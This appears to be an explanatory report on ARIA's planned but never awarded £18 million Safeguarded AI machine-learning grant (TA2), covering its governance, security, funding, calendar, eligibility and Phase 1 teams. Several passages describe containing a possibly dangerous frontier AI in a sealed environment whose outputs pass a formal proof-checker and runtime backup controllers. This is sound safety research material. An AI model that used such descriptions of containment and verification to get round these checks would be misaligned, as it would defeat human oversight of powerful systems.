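# ARIA's £18 million call for a Safeguarded AI machine-learning organisation (Technical Area 2)

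## What did ARIA want to fund, and why a new organisation?

In 2025 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a UK public body that funds ambitious research, planned to give a single £18 million grant to a non-profit organisation to carry out the machine-learning research in ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. In a first phase that year, ARIA paid a few teams to write full proposals. It then announced in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that it had cancelled the second phase, and it never awarded the £18 million.

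An Act of Parliament created ARIA, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology sponsors it. A Programme Director runs each ARIA programme, decides what to fund and has wide freedom to change course. Each programme must aim for something that could bring very large social and economic returns and is unlikely to happen without ARIA's money. Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme, began in 2024. Its Programme Director at the time was David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad". Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and winner of the 2018 Turing Award, joined as Scientific Director in August 2024. According to ARIA's *Yoshua Bengio joins Safeguarded AI as Scientific Director* (2024), Bengio was already looking for efficient ways to give strong assurance that an AI system will not take harmful actions.

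### The gatekeeper

The programme grew out of dissatisfaction with the usual ways of showing that an AI system is safe. Dalrymple (2024) considered two of them in *Safeguarded AI*, the thesis on which ARIA built the programme. In an evaluation, testers ask a model a finite set of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe. In red-teaming, skilled users try to provoke the worst behaviour they can. Both methods can reveal problems, but neither gives much confidence that a model has none, because users will later try prompts that the testers did not and build the model into larger software systems that the testers never saw.

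Dalrymple wanted a stronger kind of statement. Let I be the family of all the starting conditions that a system might plausibly meet, infinitely many of them, and let C be any one of these. The guarantee then reads:

For every C in I, P(unsafe outcome | C) ≤ p

Here p is a small probability fixed in advance. A finite sample of conditions cannot establish a claim about every C, so the claim requires a proof that covers the system's effects on the world as well as its outputs.

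Dalrymple proposed obtaining such proofs with a "gatekeeper", a system that checks an AI agent's actions against a model of the world and a safety specification. Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, would do much of the work of building it. One early application Dalrymple suggested was balancing an electricity grid, where supply has to match demand from moment to moment and storage and renewable generation make this harder.

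Power engineers would begin by writing a world-model, a mathematical description of the grid, of what a controller can observe and do, and of how the grid responds. AI assistants of roughly human ability would help, for instance by extracting figures from spreadsheets and design drawings and by proposing additions to the model, which the engineers would review much as programmers review one another's code. The model has to represent both events whose odds an engineer can estimate and events for which nobody can defend a single probability. For the second kind, it has to cover a whole class of possibilities. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for theoretical work on the modelling language, therefore defined correctness as a limit on the probability of harm that holds across the whole class.

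The engineers and others with a stake in the grid would also write the safety specification. In Dalrymple's example, the probability that someone comes to harm when the AI controller acts, but would not have if it had done nothing, must be less than one in ten thousand. A specification for a grid might instead cap the chance of a blackout over the next hour.

A much more capable AI, possibly one too dangerous to release, would then work in a sealed environment to produce a controller for the grid and a proof certificate. The certificate would record why the controller meets the specification, in enough detail for a simple program to check. That program, itself formally verified, would accept or reject the controller. A rejection might come with a counterexample, a situation where the controller breaks the specification, which the developers could feed back into training. Only an accepted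 controller would go into service. Checking a proof is comparatively easy even when finding it is extremely hard, so nobody would need to trust the AI that found it.

For some systems, proving safety in advance for all possible cases would take far too much computation, so Dalrymple suggested checking safety during operation. Before each action of the main controller, a fast verifier checks whether a more cautious backup controller could still bring the grid to a safe state afterwards. If the answer is no, or does not arrive in time, the backup takes over at once. This is safe by induction, because the check at the previous step showed that the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state.

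The certificate proves a fact only about the world-model. If the engineers have left out a way the grid can fail, the grid can still fail that way while the certificate remains valid. To address this, Dalrymple proposed keeping the models readable, so that teams of people could audit them, and monitoring incoming data for signs that the real system had departed from the model. Under this scheme, people have to trust a document that experts can read and debate instead of an inscrutable neural network, which is a real gain even though the experts can still be wrong.

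### What the machine-learning research was for

ARIA divided the programme into three technical areas. Technical Area 1 (TA1), "Scaffolding", would build the open-source languages and software for writing world-models and specifications and checking proofs. Technical Area 2 (TA2), "Machine Learning", would develop the AI components that help to write the models, reason about them, verify safety and train controllers. Technical Area 3 (TA3), "Applications", would test the workflow in particular industries. ARIA has since redirected the programme and reused the TA2 label. The 2026 TA2 covers applications, with cybersecurity first, as Nora Ammann sets out in the redirected programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*.

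TA2 would not have trained a frontier model from scratch. The plan was to take existing models and adapt copies of them to different jobs. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for Phase 1 proposals, gave the work four objectives:

- TA2(a), world-modelling: train AI systems to put human knowledge into a formal model that people can audit, that agrees with current science, and that predicts the effects of any relevant intervention.
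- TA2(b), coherent reasoning: find efficient ways to draw correct conclusions from such a model. Exact calculation is often out of reach, so a neural network might learn to approximate the answers (a technique called amortised inference) or might guide a conventional search algorithm towards them.
- TA2(c), safety verification: establish whether a given action or plan meets the specification, and reject it if the probability of a violation exceeds the threshold.
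- TA2(d), policy training: train the controller itself, or "policy", to do its job well and to stay safe over a limited period, with a backup that performs less well but is safe in a wider range of situations.

The programme's standard of verification became less strict during 2024. Dalrymple's early thesis required sound bounds, meaning proven upper limits on the probability of a violation. In August, the revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) also allowed estimates that are only asymptotically correct. These approach the true probability as the computer does more work, but there is no guarantee of how close they are at any given moment, so researchers would have to supplement them with an adversarial search for the worst cases. Dalrymple called the feasibility of relying on proofs found by AI "uncertain" and wanted to explore both routes in parallel. Although "provable safety" remained the programme's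 slogan, an organisation could therefore have met the TA2 objectives with a well-founded estimate of risk and no proof in the ordinary sense.

Each technical area was meant to answer a particular kind of sceptic. TA2 addressed those who accept that people can specify real-world safety, but think that training an AI system to provably satisfy the specification would cost too much, or sacrifice too much performance, to compete with ordinary AI. Dalrymple proposed to refute this with a demonstration. TA2 researchers would train a controller for a complex and important system, put verifiable bounds on its probability of causing harm, and show that it performed better and withstood shocks better than controllers without such bounds. TA3 teams would supply the benchmarks. The demonstration would take place in simulation, and TA3 would address whether any company would adopt such a controller.

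Dalrymple had a strategic reason for caring so much about competitiveness. The thesis contains a simple game-theoretic model in which rival AI developers decide whether to commit to using superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees. Their decision depends on how many years of research the safe route needs and what fraction of the profits of unconstrained AI it yields along the way. Dalrymple put current perceptions at 30 years and 3 per cent, which creates a deadlock in which no player wants to cooperate. A successful programme might shift them to 13 years and 6 per cent, and the game would become a stag hunt, in which cooperation is rational for each player who expects the others to cooperate. The model is crude and its numbers are assumptions, but it explains why an agency worried about catastrophic risk would spend money on making grid controllers perform well.

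### Why one organisation

ARIA spread the theoretical part of TA1 over many grants, expecting to make 10 to 16 awards out of £3.5 million in the first year. For TA2, however, Dalrymple's early thesis already called for "a major R&D effort within a single institution". It divided the work into four formal sub-areas: world-modelling, proof search, training for certifiable systems, and a "sociotechnical gate" at which affected groups would deliberate about acceptable risks and decide on releases.

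Dalrymple saw no use for the sub-areas with only one award to make, so the August revision replaced them with the four objectives. The sociotechnical work moved to TA1, because ARIA expected to fund several academic groups to do it and to publish the results openly. By contrast, ARIA's *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest* warned that much of the research left in TA2 would not be public by default.

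There was a technical argument for keeping that research together, though it did not make a single organisation necessary. In the Phase 1 call, ARIA described the four objectives as interdependent and advised against pursuing them in isolation or one after another. A verifier needs a world-model to verify against, and a controller is easier to certify if its trainers had the verifier in mind. But Dalrymple had said in both versions of the thesis that most of the machine-learning tasks could be decoupled, and the programme already planned quarterly workshops where separate teams would agree on how their pieces fitted together.

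Misuse was the greater concern. ARIA distinguished accidents, in which an AI system solves a problem its operator did not intend, from misuse, in which it solves a problem that society finds unacceptable. A technique for making AI systems satisfy their specifications reduces accidents, but it works equally well for malicious specifications, and Dalrymple expected successful TA2 research to make misuse substantially easier. An organisation can publish a withheld model later, but it cannot recall one once copies are circulating. Each additional grant-holder would have added another place from which a model could leak.

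ARIA therefore asked for unusually strong security. The organisation would work in a closed environment and guard its model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained neural network) and most of its concrete algorithmic ideas. The thesis mentioned strict non-disclosure agreements and controls on staff devices, and recommended trade secrets over patents for most inventions. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the call for Phase 2 proposals, compared the arrangement to a "secure production facility" that would contain frontier AI and release only narrower applications with mathematical guarantees.

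Locks and non-disclosure agreements don't prevent bad decisions by the people who control the technology, so ARIA also wanted a diverse board whose sole mission would be to ensure that the organisation developed and released its technology in the service of humanity at large. The board's remit would cover algorithms, models, code, products and access for outside users, and research teams in TA1 would test its procedures for weaknesses. When ARIA (2024) first asked for expressions of interest in TA2, it already made funding conditional on "highly robust governance mechanisms" as well as technical ability.

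ARIA also moved towards a new body because of these demands. Dalrymple was at first willing to consider a unit or subsidiary of an existing organisation. By 2025 ARIA insisted on a non-profit with its own board, either wholly new or affiliated to a company or university. It did not expect a for-profit company, or a university acting as direct host, to meet its standards of governance and security.

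Secrecy is hard to reconcile with a programme meant to let people trust AI systems on the basis of evidence. The division between the technical areas partly resolves this, because TA1's languages and proof-checker would be open to all, so a regulator or a rival could check a certificate without learning how the TA2 organisation had found it. Secrecy can also make competitors suspicious and lead them to work faster. ARIA hoped to counter that by having the organisation share safety-critical information with counterparts abroad wherever this served its mission.

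The design's main weakness was that it depended on a single recipient. TA1 could carry on if one of its dozen theory groups disappointed, but TA2 had no other group to fall back on. Other parts of the programme also relied on the TA2 organisation, which was to approve the requirements for TA1's software in 2026 and take over maintenance of the code in 2027. Both versions of Dalrymple's thesis list as unresolved whether ARIA could find strong enough participants for TA2 in the UK, or persuade them to move there.

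## How were the money and the calendar arranged?

ARIA began looking for people to run the new organisation in August 2024, eight months before it offered any money. ARIA's *Request for Expressions of Interest* (2024) invited anyone interested to submit a short, non-binding form. Individuals could volunteer as founders, staff or advisers, and existing organisations could offer to set up an affiliated non-profit or join as partners. ARIA might then make introductions. The request named no sum for the eventual grant, but said that the first funding call would open "later this year" and that ARIA would support several groups for about four months while they wrote full proposals.

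The call did not open in 2024. In a later, undated version of the request, ARIA moved it to 2025 and put the grant at £18 million. ARIA said the money was to "kickstart" the research, which suggests it did not expect to be the only funder for long.

The idea of a planning stage predates both requests. In an early version of the programme thesis, ARIA proposed a "Phase 0" for TA2, which would pay for initial exploration and for writing a full proposal. By 2025 this had become Phase 1.

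### Phase 1

ARIA opened Phase 1 on 2 April 2025 and closed it on 30 April. It set aside £1 million for up to five teams, each with the equivalent of one or two full-time staff, to spend three and a half months writing a proposal for Phase 2. Their only other task was to give ARIA a brief report on progress and costs at the end. Each team could have at least two meetings of about 90 minutes with Dalrymple and Bengio to discuss its plans.

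An even split of the £1 million among five teams would give each £200,000. The teams may have received less, since the £1 million was a total for the whole phase and each applicant submitted its own budget. £200,000 is about £29,000 per person per month for a team of two, or £57,000 for a team of one, far more than most salaries. Some of the rest could have gone on professional advice, since ARIA was prepared to consider legal, accountancy and regulatory costs connected with incorporation, which it normally excludes.

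ARIA said it divided the process to help more teams produce a thoughtful, detailed proposal and to reduce the risk of the large award. The first reason is plausible, because a Phase 2 proposal could run to 50 pages and had to explain how to found, govern and secure a research organisation, which few people can do properly in their spare time. Phase 1 would cost ARIA at most £1 million, less than 6 per cent of the £18 million award, and would reduce the risk by letting it watch several teams develop their ideas before it chose one.

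ARIA reserved the right to pass the general ideas in a team's answers about governance to other applicants, unless they concerned that team's own competitive advantage, such as its recruitment plans. A team could object, and ARIA would decide case by case. A losing team's good idea for a board structure might therefore have ended up in a rival's organisation. This makes sense if the aim is to find the best structure, but it is less attractive to the team that had the idea. ARIA's procurement plans also included £25,000 for a one-month outside report, in support of TA2, on how to design organisations that develop artificial general intelligence (ARIA, 2025).

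Other parts of Safeguarded AI handled risk differently. For TA3, the applications area, ARIA (2024) also planned two phases, with £5.4 million for ten teams in the first and £8.4 million in the second. ARIA would thus distribute nearly 40% of the TA3 money in the first phase, compared with about 5% in TA2. In the call for TA1's software and user interfaces, ARIA (2025) scheduled a "go/no-go" decision 12 months into projects of 27 to 30 months, so that it could drop a team after seeing a year's work. The TA2 plan had technical milestones and quarterly reports but no equivalent decision point. ARIA would have done most of its checking before the research began, based on documents and conversations.

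This made it important that ARIA could choose no one. ARIA warned applicants in April that it would set a high bar and "may choose to fund zero teams" if none gave it enough confidence. When Dalrymple explained the cancellation in November, he told ARIA that he had already thought it more likely that no team would be funded.

### Phase 2 and the late applications

ARIA opened Phase 2 on 25 June 2025, with a deadline of 1 October. The winner would do the research from the start of 2026 to the end of 2027, when the whole programme was due to finish.

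Teams without Phase 1 funding could apply on the same terms as funded teams. The call was open for 14 weeks, but they could start preparing earlier because ARIA had published the full list of questions with the Phase 1 call on 2 April, almost exactly six months before the deadline. Phase 1 teams gained paid time and the chance to find out from Dalrymple and Bengio whether they were on the right track.

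ARIA also offered the second of these benefits to teams that missed the April deadline. They could submit a late Phase 1 application, a shorter proposal that ARIA would judge by the same criteria. Successful teams would meet the programme team, including Bengio, but would receive no money. ARIA's *Phase 1* (2025), a notice on the Global Talent Jobs website dated 26 June, advertised this route and gave 17 August as the deadline. Rejected teams could still apply for Phase 2.

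The late route was more useful to teams that applied early. A team that applied on 17 August had just over six weeks until the Phase 2 deadline, and ARIA had to review its application before arranging a meeting. Advice received in September might have improved a proposal, but it would have come too late for the team to rebuild it.

### The £3.6 million from other funders

Phase 2 applicants also had to provide credible evidence of commitments from other funders worth at least 20 per cent of ARIA's grant, or £3.6 million for the full £18 million. These commitments could be conditional on ARIA making its award. With the full grant, the winner would therefore have had at least £21.6 million, or £10.8 million a year over two years.

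ARIA's requirement for outside funding became stricter over time. ARIA at first described co-funding by a partner as an ideal. In August 2024 it said it strongly expected the organisation to find another source of money before the programme's end in 2027. The undated request dropped this from its list of expected characteristics, though applicants would still have to discuss outside fundraising. In April 2025 ARIA set a figure for the outside funding and required evidence of it before making the award.

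Phase 1 had no such condition. Under ARIA's *Call for proposals* (2025), a set of administrative questions for Phase 1 applicants, ARIA would pay 100 per cent of project costs, and a contribution was welcome but "not essential". The Phase 2 questions, also titled *Call for proposals* (2025), include no commitment to cover all costs and ask how much "ARIA funding" the applicant needs.

ARIA wanted the extra money to cover organisational expenses outside the research and to enlarge the research budget. It also asked applicants how they would become independent of ARIA in the long run, and an organisation with a second funder from the start would have been closer to independence. Accepting conditional promises made sense because a donor will hesitate to support an organisation that may never exist, and ARIA did not want to be the sole supporter of one. If the donor's promise takes effect only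 when ARIA pays, neither has to commit money before the other does.

Even so, the £3.6 million would have been harder for some applicants to raise than for others. ARIA asked for money from "non-ARIA sources" and did not exclude a parent company, so a large AI developer setting up an affiliated non-profit could apparently have supplied the full amount itself. A new founding team had until 1 October to persuade a philanthropist or investor to back a non-profit with no track record. Outside money could also create the problem that ARIA's governance rules were meant to prevent, since a funder who provides a sixth of the budget may expect some influence over decisions.

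### A third of the programme

The £18 million grant was 31 per cent of Safeguarded AI's £59 million. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* page listed the £1 million for Phase 1 separately. Including it brings TA2's total to £19 million, or 32 per cent.

ARIA planned to give a single TA2 organisation £18 million, more than it budgeted for any other part of the programme. It offered £14.2 million for TA1's software and interfaces, to be shared by three to six teams, and planned £13.8 million for the two phases of TA3. Together with the £3.5 million for the first year of TA1's theory work, these budgets come to £49.5 million, which leaves £9.5 million of the programme's £59 million for everything else. ARIA could hardly have paid for a second TA2 organisation of the same size without taking money from the other areas.

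### The calendar

The table puts the process in order. The entries marked "planned" are dates that ARIA announced in advance.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | First request for expressions of interest, with a call promised "later this year" |
| Later, undated | Second request, with a grant of £18 million and a call in 2025 |
| 2 April 2025 | Phase 1 opens |
| 30 April 2025 | Phase 1 closes |
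| 19 May 2025 | Review of Phase 1 proposals (planned) |
| 30 May 2025 | Phase 1 decisions (planned) |
| 25 June 2025 | Phase 2 opens |
| 27 June 2025 | Last day for signing Phase 1 grants, four weeks after the decisions (planned) |
| 17 August 2025 | Deadline for late Phase 1 applications |
| End of September 2025 | Phase 1 work ends (planned) |
| 1 October 2025 | Deadline for Phase 2 |
| 27 October 2025 | Review of Phase 2 proposals (planned) |
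| November 2025 | Interviews with shortlisted Phase 2 applicants (planned) |
| 17 November or December 2025 | Final Phase 2 decision (planned; ARIA gave both dates) |
| 28 November 2025 | ARIA publishes its account of why it stopped the selection |
| Early 2026 to end of 2027 | Phase 2 research (planned) |

A team that signed its Phase 1 grant on 27 June, the last day ARIA allowed, had 96 days until the Phase 2 deadline, about ten days less than the promised three and a half months. To get the full period, it had to start by the middle of June. But ARIA gave itself until 13 June, ten working days after the decision, to hold a first call with the team, and the two sides still had to agree on a budget and milestones while ARIA carried out its checks. ARIA seems to have moved reasonably fast, because by 25 June it could write that it had funded "a handful of teams". Losing ten days would not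 have ruined a good proposal, but it mattered more to a team that also had to find £3.6 million over the summer.

The call gives conflicting dates for telling Phase 2 applicants the outcome. In one paragraph, ARIA planned interviews in November and expected to tell candidates its final selection in December. In the timetable directly below, successful and unsuccessful applicants hear on 17 November, and the grant is signed within four weeks, by 15 December. "Final" could have meant after the checks and negotiations, but a simpler explanation is that ARIA reused the Phase 1 timetable, whose wording is almost identical, and changed the dates without adjusting it to the longer process.

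December was the more realistic of the two. Under ARIA's review process, Dalrymple and at least two technical reviewers would assess each eligible proposal, meet the shortlisted applicants, and then discuss them together. Dalrymple would then defend a recommendation at a formal selection meeting, and ARIA's chief executive would give final approval. The review of proposals was set for 27 October, so a decision on 17 November left three weeks for all the later steps.

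A December decision would have left the research short of time instead. Because the programme had a fixed end, moving the first call from 2024 to April 2025 had already used up any spare time. If ARIA had chosen a winner in December and taken four weeks to sign the grant, the money would have arrived in January 2026. The organisation had to approve the requirements for TA1's software by May, so a body founded for the purpose would have had about four months to hire people able to judge them. Time would have been just as short at the end of the grant, because ARIA scheduled the handover of TA1's code for August or September 2027, only a few months before the TA2 grant would have run out.

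## Who could apply, and what did they have to show?

ARIA required a UK-based non-profit with its own board and legal structure, though the organisation did not have to be founded from scratch. ARIA would consider anyone willing to create one, from a few researchers with no employer backing them to a large AI company.

### Who could host the research

These terms were much narrower than ARIA's usual ones. In its general guidance of May 2024, ARIA (2024) welcomed applications from individuals, universities, charities, public research bodies and companies of every size. For TA2 it excluded for-profit companies and universities acting as direct hosts, citing doubts about their governance and security in a footnote to the Phase 2 call. ARIA did not elaborate, but it probably had these doubts because a company's directors answer to shareholders who want a return, and a university rewards its researchers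 for publishing, which the TA2 organisation would often have had to forbid. For the 2026 TA2, whose teams build verified security software, ARIA again invites academia, industry and non-profits.

ARIA took some time to settle on this rule. In the early thesis, ARIA would have accepted a unit or subsidiary of an existing organisation. In August 2024 it asked for "a single non-profit organisation", either new or affiliated to an existing one. In a later, undated request that was otherwise almost the same, ARIA asked only for "a single organisation" and changed the board's "sole mission" of serving humanity to its "key mission". A board with a key mission can have others, such as earning money for investors, so the two edits look like an attempt to make room for commercial founders, though ARIA never explained them. In the April 2025 call, ARIA restored both "non-profit" and "sole" and added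 the explicit exclusions. Anyone who had planned a company based on the undated request then had four weeks to change their plans.

ARIA gave a non-exhaustive list of four kinds of eligible applicant. The organisation they founded could not be commercial. A new founding team could set up a non-profit from scratch. A leading AI company could create an affiliated non-profit and so, in ARIA's words, expand "the market for their AI capabilities" into critical infrastructure. A company that already had an infrastructure business could do the same and become an early supplier of guaranteed-safe AI. An academic institution could also create an affiliated non-profit, alone or with partners. ARIA's models for this were the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical laboratory in London, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI.

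An affiliated non-profit could share a brand and staff with its parent, accept its funding and sign licensing agreements with it. Only the boards and legal structures had to be separate.

A large American AI developer could not have taken the grant itself or passed it to a London office, since the office would have been part of a for-profit company. It would have had to found a British non-profit, such as a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders, and give it a board with the sole mission that ARIA prescribed. The developer could then have lent the non-profit its name, seconded engineers to it, and licensed one of its frontier models for the researchers to adapt. Under ARIA's standard terms, the non-profit would have owned whatever they built. The developer would have needed a licence to use the results in its own products, and the non-profit's board would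 have decided whether to grant one.

ARIA's definition did not specify whether the parent could appoint the non-profit's directors, or whether one person could sit on both boards. A non-profit that relies on its parent's model and engineers is also not very independent, whatever its constitution says, because the parent can withdraw them. ARIA addressed these problems only through the questions that applicants had to answer in their proposals.

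The location rules were also stricter than usual. ARIA can fund work done mainly abroad if it thinks a programme will benefit, but the TA2 organisation had to be in the UK. Foreign citizens could apply if they were willing to relocate. One route was the Global Talent visa, for leading researchers and technologists. Under current guidance, ARIA can support a person's application for this visa if they work on an eligible award at an approved UK research organisation. A new non-profit would presumably have needed approval before its staff could use this route, although other visas exist.

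ARIA was less clear about how much of the work could happen outside the UK. In April it counted a proposal as a strong case for the UK if more than half of its costs fell there. In the Phase 2 criteria it dropped the threshold and referred only to performing the project in the UK, but in the accompanying form it kept a threshold of more than half of costs and staff time. A team that wanted to leave some engineers abroad could have met the form's threshold and still had a weaker case under the criteria.

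### The proposals

Phase 1 applicants had four pages to state the mission and technical aims of TA2 in their own words, describe their technical team or how they would recruit one, give "broad-stroke" answers to the governance questions, and say how they would work these out in full. They also had to say what might stop them and give evidence that they could lead a successful organisation, raise money and act in the public interest. Late applicants had to provide the same information in three pages.

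ARIA expected Phase 2 applications to be 30 to 50 pages long, with up to 10 pages for five technical questions and up to 40 for nine organisational ones. The 50 pages also had to include a one-page summary, an account of the main obstacles and a description of the team, so applicants could not use both allowances in full. Evidence of outside funding and the administrative form did not count towards the limit.

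ARIA allowed four times as many pages for organisation as for machine learning, but it did not publish any weighting, so the page limits don't show how much each part counted. Organisation may have needed more space because a plan for uncertain research can only be a sketch, since the team will abandon much of it, whereas the founders have to settle a board's powers before there is anything for the board to control. ARIA also wrote that it did not "have the answers" on the most robust governance structure and was partly asking applicants to find them.

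Applicants had to describe their team, including people who had not yet joined. Ideally, they would attach letters from the researchers they hoped to hire, promising to join if ARIA made the award. ARIA accepted similar conditional promises from other funders.

### The technical questions

ARIA first asked which research directions the team would try, and why each was promising and difficult. It encouraged long lists, expecting the team to drop most ideas as it learned what worked. It then asked how the team would use AI systems that were becoming able to do AI research.

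The third question was about dividing money, computing power and people among the four objectives over 2026 and 2027. Applicants had to plan around the schedule of the rest of the programme. The theorists in TA1 would not deliver a full specification of the modelling language until September 2026, nine months into the TA2 grant, and the software built on it would not be complete until August or September 2027. For the first nine months, TA2 researchers would have had to train AI systems to write and check models in an unfinished language. Dalrymple had listed as unresolved, in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* (2024), the August revision of the thesis, how each part of the programme could start before the parts it depended on were ready, perhaps by using preliminary versions. TA3 would narrow its applications to two to four in July 2026, so a TA2 team also had to begin without knowing which industries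 its work was for.

For the last two questions, applicants had to propose a quantitative metric for each of the four objectives and measure a baseline with off-the-shelf tools. They then had to forecast how each metric would change over two years, given their own work and general progress in AI, which they were to assume would not slow down.

A made-up example shows why ARIA wanted the second half of the forecast. Suppose an off-the-shelf model can turn 30 per cent of a set of engineering documents into correct formal models, and a team expects to reach 85 per cent by the end of 2027. If ordinary commercial models would reach 75 per cent by then without TA2, the team's own contribution is 10 points rather than 55, and ARIA has to decide whether that is worth £18 million. Applicants had an incentive to underestimate everyone else's progress, but a low estimate would have been hard to reconcile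 with an ambitious answer to the question about automated research, because AI systems that sped up a small non-profit would also speed up its larger competitors. General progress in AI later led Dalrymple to doubt the value of the whole award, as he told ARIA in November 2025.

### The organisational questions

Several of the nine questions were about the risk that the organisation would drift from its purpose. ARIA asked for a mission statement and a legal form that would keep future profits from compromising it. The forms it suggested ranged from an unincorporated association, which in English law does not exist separately from its members, to a community interest company, whose assets the law reserves for the benefit of the community. Applicants also had to explain how they would make essential features, such as non-profit status, "as far as possible, immutable". The people who control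 an organisation can usually amend its constitution, and they will be most tempted to do so when its technology has become valuable. However, making a rule immutable also prevents the board from correcting it if it turns out to be a bad one.

Applicants had to set out the board's powers, its procedure for choosing and replacing members, and the incentives that would make the members do their job. A board with a formal veto may never use it, for instance because its members owe their seats to the chief executive or learn only what the managers choose to tell them.

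The questions about money were probably the hardest to answer consistently. The organisation had to find lasting income apart from ARIA's grant while remaining a non-profit and withholding dangerous technology. If it relied on selling licences, it would lose revenue for every month it held technology back, while relying on donations would leave it dependent on its donors' patience. ARIA asked how the organisation would make decisions about licensing and release, and how it would prevent its inventions from passing to others through a restructuring, a spin-off or an exclusive licence. Without such a safeguard, a company could have acquired everything of value in the organisation while it remained legally a non-profit.

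ARIA also required applicants to say what incentives they would set for their staff, since employees who hold shares in a product, or hope to found a start-up, have a reason to favour its release. Applicants also had to explain how they would obtain enough computing power and money without compromising the integrity of their governance. This would have been the hardest question for the American developer's non-profit, because its parent was the obvious supplier of both.

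On security, ARIA asked applicants what the organisation would protect and which parts of its work needed the most protection. It referred them to examples of suitable measures in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the American research institute RAND.

ARIA also asked how the organisation would run from day to day, where its office would be, and how it would recruit first-rate scientists and engineers. It would have had to compete with AI companies for them. A team could apply without a chief executive if it had a plan for finding a full-time one.

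In the remaining questions, applicants had to show how the organisation would remain an asset to the UK, keep most of its research and spending there, and work with bodies such as the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government. They also had to propose ways of cooperating with foreign safety institutes and leading AI companies, so that systems would work together and nobody felt pressure to sacrifice safety for speed. ARIA was particularly interested in countries whose citizens do not need clearance under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, the UK's vetting scheme for foreign researchers in sensitive fields. Serving the UK and cooperating internationally can conflict. For example, a board whose sole mission is to serve humanity might conclude that it should share a technique that the British government would rather keep in the UK. ARIA did not say which aim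 should then take priority.

### Criteria and review

ARIA used the same four criteria in both phases:

- a credible ability to carry out the research, judged in Phase 2 by the technical answers, the team's record and its prospects of hiring
- a credible ability to build a suitable organisation around the research, judged in Phase 2 by the organisational answers and the outside funding
- motivation and fit, including deep knowledge of the problem
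- benefit to the UK

In its review rules for TA2, ARIA told reviewers to score each criterion and then use their judgement to give the whole proposal a score, rather than adding or averaging. ARIA expected proposals to "spike", meaning they would be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others. This is a sensible way to choose a portfolio, where one project can make up for another's faults, but it suits a single award less well, because a TA2 organisation with brilliant researchers and careless security would have been what ARIA feared.

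The review began with checks on identity, national security, conflicts of interest and format. Dalrymple and a technical member of staff would then read each proposal independently, and ARIA would reject it for poor quality at this stage only if both agreed. In Phase 1, at least three expert reviewers besides Dalrymple would assess the remaining proposals, two of them from outside ARIA and at least one based in the UK. For the much larger Phase 2 award, the minimum was two reviewers. Reviewers gave scores and recommendations, but none of them could advance or reject an applicant. If Dalrymple had a conflict of interest, another Programme Director would take over the evaluation.

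ARIA asked for up to 40 pages on how to constitute and control an organisation, but did not promise that anyone with expertise in the subject would read them. Under its rules, technical reviewers were to assess "the technical elements of the proposal only", and there was no provision for a separate panel on law or governance. The reviewers would discuss governance when they met to compare the shortlisted proposals, and ARIA could have added people with relevant experience.

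Under its current general guidance, ARIA does not let staff meet potential applicants one to one while a call is open, in order to keep the competition fair. TA2 had an exception for funded teams and successful late applicants, who could meet Dalrymple after the Phase 2 call had opened, even though he would recommend the winner.

### Intellectual property

In the August 2024 thesis and both requests for expressions of interest, ARIA expected the TA2 organisation to keep most patentable inventions as trade secrets. To obtain a patent, an inventor has to publish how the invention works, which is a problem if it could be misused. A trade secret avoids publication but offers no protection against a competitor who discovers the same thing independently. If the organisation did seek patents, it would not have to sign a non-aggression pledge, a promise not to enforce them against others. ARIA later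 left it to applicants to decide how to handle inventions.

In the 2025 calls, ARIA still required a secure environment but set no rules on intellectual property. Applicants had to propose their own, using ARIA's standard terms as the default and justifying any departure. Under those terms, a grant recipient owns what it invents. It must give the inventors preference when it licenses their work, and it can take only limited equity or royalties in return. ARIA charges a small royalty if the rights go to an organisation outside the UK, and UK public bodies must be able to buy the resulting products at the best price offered to any customer.

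ARIA wrote these terms to encourage start-ups, and they fit TA2 badly. A researcher who left the organisation to found a company would have had a preferential claim to a licence, but ARIA wanted applicants to ensure that the technology always stayed under the non-profit's control, so a careful applicant would have had to argue against the default terms.

Ideas about governance were the exception to this secrecy. ARIA kept the right to share them between teams, and it let Phase 1 applicants publish their own answers. It repeated the sharing clause in the Phase 2 form, although it would review those proposals only after the deadline, too late for competitors to use the ideas in their own proposals.

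## Who took part, and why was the £18m never awarded?

ARIA has published almost nothing about who competed for the £18 million. When it opened Phase 2 in June 2025, it said it had funded "a handful of teams" in Phase 1. In its notice on the archived call, ARIA gives only the maximum number of teams, five. By contrast, ARIA publishes the titles and leaders of 22 projects for TA1's theory work.

A third-party funding database lists three Phase 1 recipients: Conjecture, for a project called "Cognitive Emulation"; Recursive Safeguarding Limited, a group that includes Younesse Kaddar, Rob Cornish and Sam Staton; and the Manufacturing Technology Centre, for a project called "SHIELD". The database cites ARIA's programme page, but the 2026 version of that page doesn't mention any of them. All three probably were recipients, and there may have been one or two more.

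### The three teams

Conjecture is a London AI company. Since 2023 its founders have used "cognitive emulation" to mean building AI systems that reason in steps a person can follow and that have only the abilities their designers intended. TA2 similarly required that engineers be able to audit a world-model that an AI had helped to write. But cognitive emulation relies on people understanding how a system reasons, whereas the gatekeeper's proof-checker can accept a certificate from an AI that nobody understands. How Conjecture meant to combine the two approaches is not public.

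Even less is known about Recursive Safeguarding's plans, but Staton also leads a TA1 theory project at the University of Oxford on categorical probability. This approach treats random processes as components that researchers can connect, with exact rules for how uncertainty passes from one to the next. An AI system that draws conclusions from a large world-model needs rules of this kind, so the team may have planned to build on the modelling language that Staton was helping to design.

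The Manufacturing Technology Centre, in Coventry, is an industrial research centre in a government-backed network that helps companies adopt new production methods. It has more expertise in manufacturing than in frontier AI and would probably have had to recruit most of its machine-learning staff. Only SHIELD's name is public.

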